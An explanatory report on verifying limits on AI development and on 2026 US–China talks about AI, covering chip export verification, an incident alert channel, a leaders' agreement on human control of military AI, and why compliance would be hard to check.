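Baker and colleagues make a more commercial case for verification. The United States restricts chip exports to whole countries partly because it can't tell how buyers will use the chips. If it could verify that a foreign data centre was doing permitted work, it might allow more sales, which would give chip companies a reason to support verification. Verification could start with a few willing buyers before any treaty existed.

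Another objection is that a system for tracking chips and researchers would give governments too much power at home. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The approval requirement would also stop one government from switching off another's chips on its own, though it could slow the response to a real violation.

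### What the United States and China have agreed

Official talks so far have been about warning and testing. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for serious AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

Five days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council called it a dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which otherwise describe much the same arrangement. Negotiators of a compute limit would have to agree on definitions much more closely, because if their countries counted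 operations slightly differently, the same run could be above the limit in one and below it in the other.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), in The Straits Times, also reports that he warned against illusions about their differences. By mid-November the incident channel was still not operating, and VOA reported that contact depended largely on senior officials speaking directly.

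Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

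Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that the Americans haven't explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. It also recalls that President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observed that by late November neither government had said how it would monitor compliance with the new understanding. Compliance would be very hard to verify, because an inspector would need to know how a commander reached a decision during a war. A limit on training would be easier to verify because it would concern large buildings in peacetime.

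The United States and China also have little practice in checking each other. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that they have barely any agreements on reducing nuclear risks. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. China did voluntarily warn the United States and others before submarine missile tests in 2024 and 2026, which suggests it may be more willing to give advance notice than to accept inspections.

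The talks could still lead to more. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding limits only later, as earlier arms-control agreements did. A working incident channel would fit that first stage, as would a joint trial of network taps at one civilian data centre in each country. The trial would require little disclosure and would show both governments what ordinary errors look like.

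Political support for limits is weak. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said that governments had to watch the technology carefully. He and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. To discuss limits on training there, they would have to discuss chips too, and the United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen summit.
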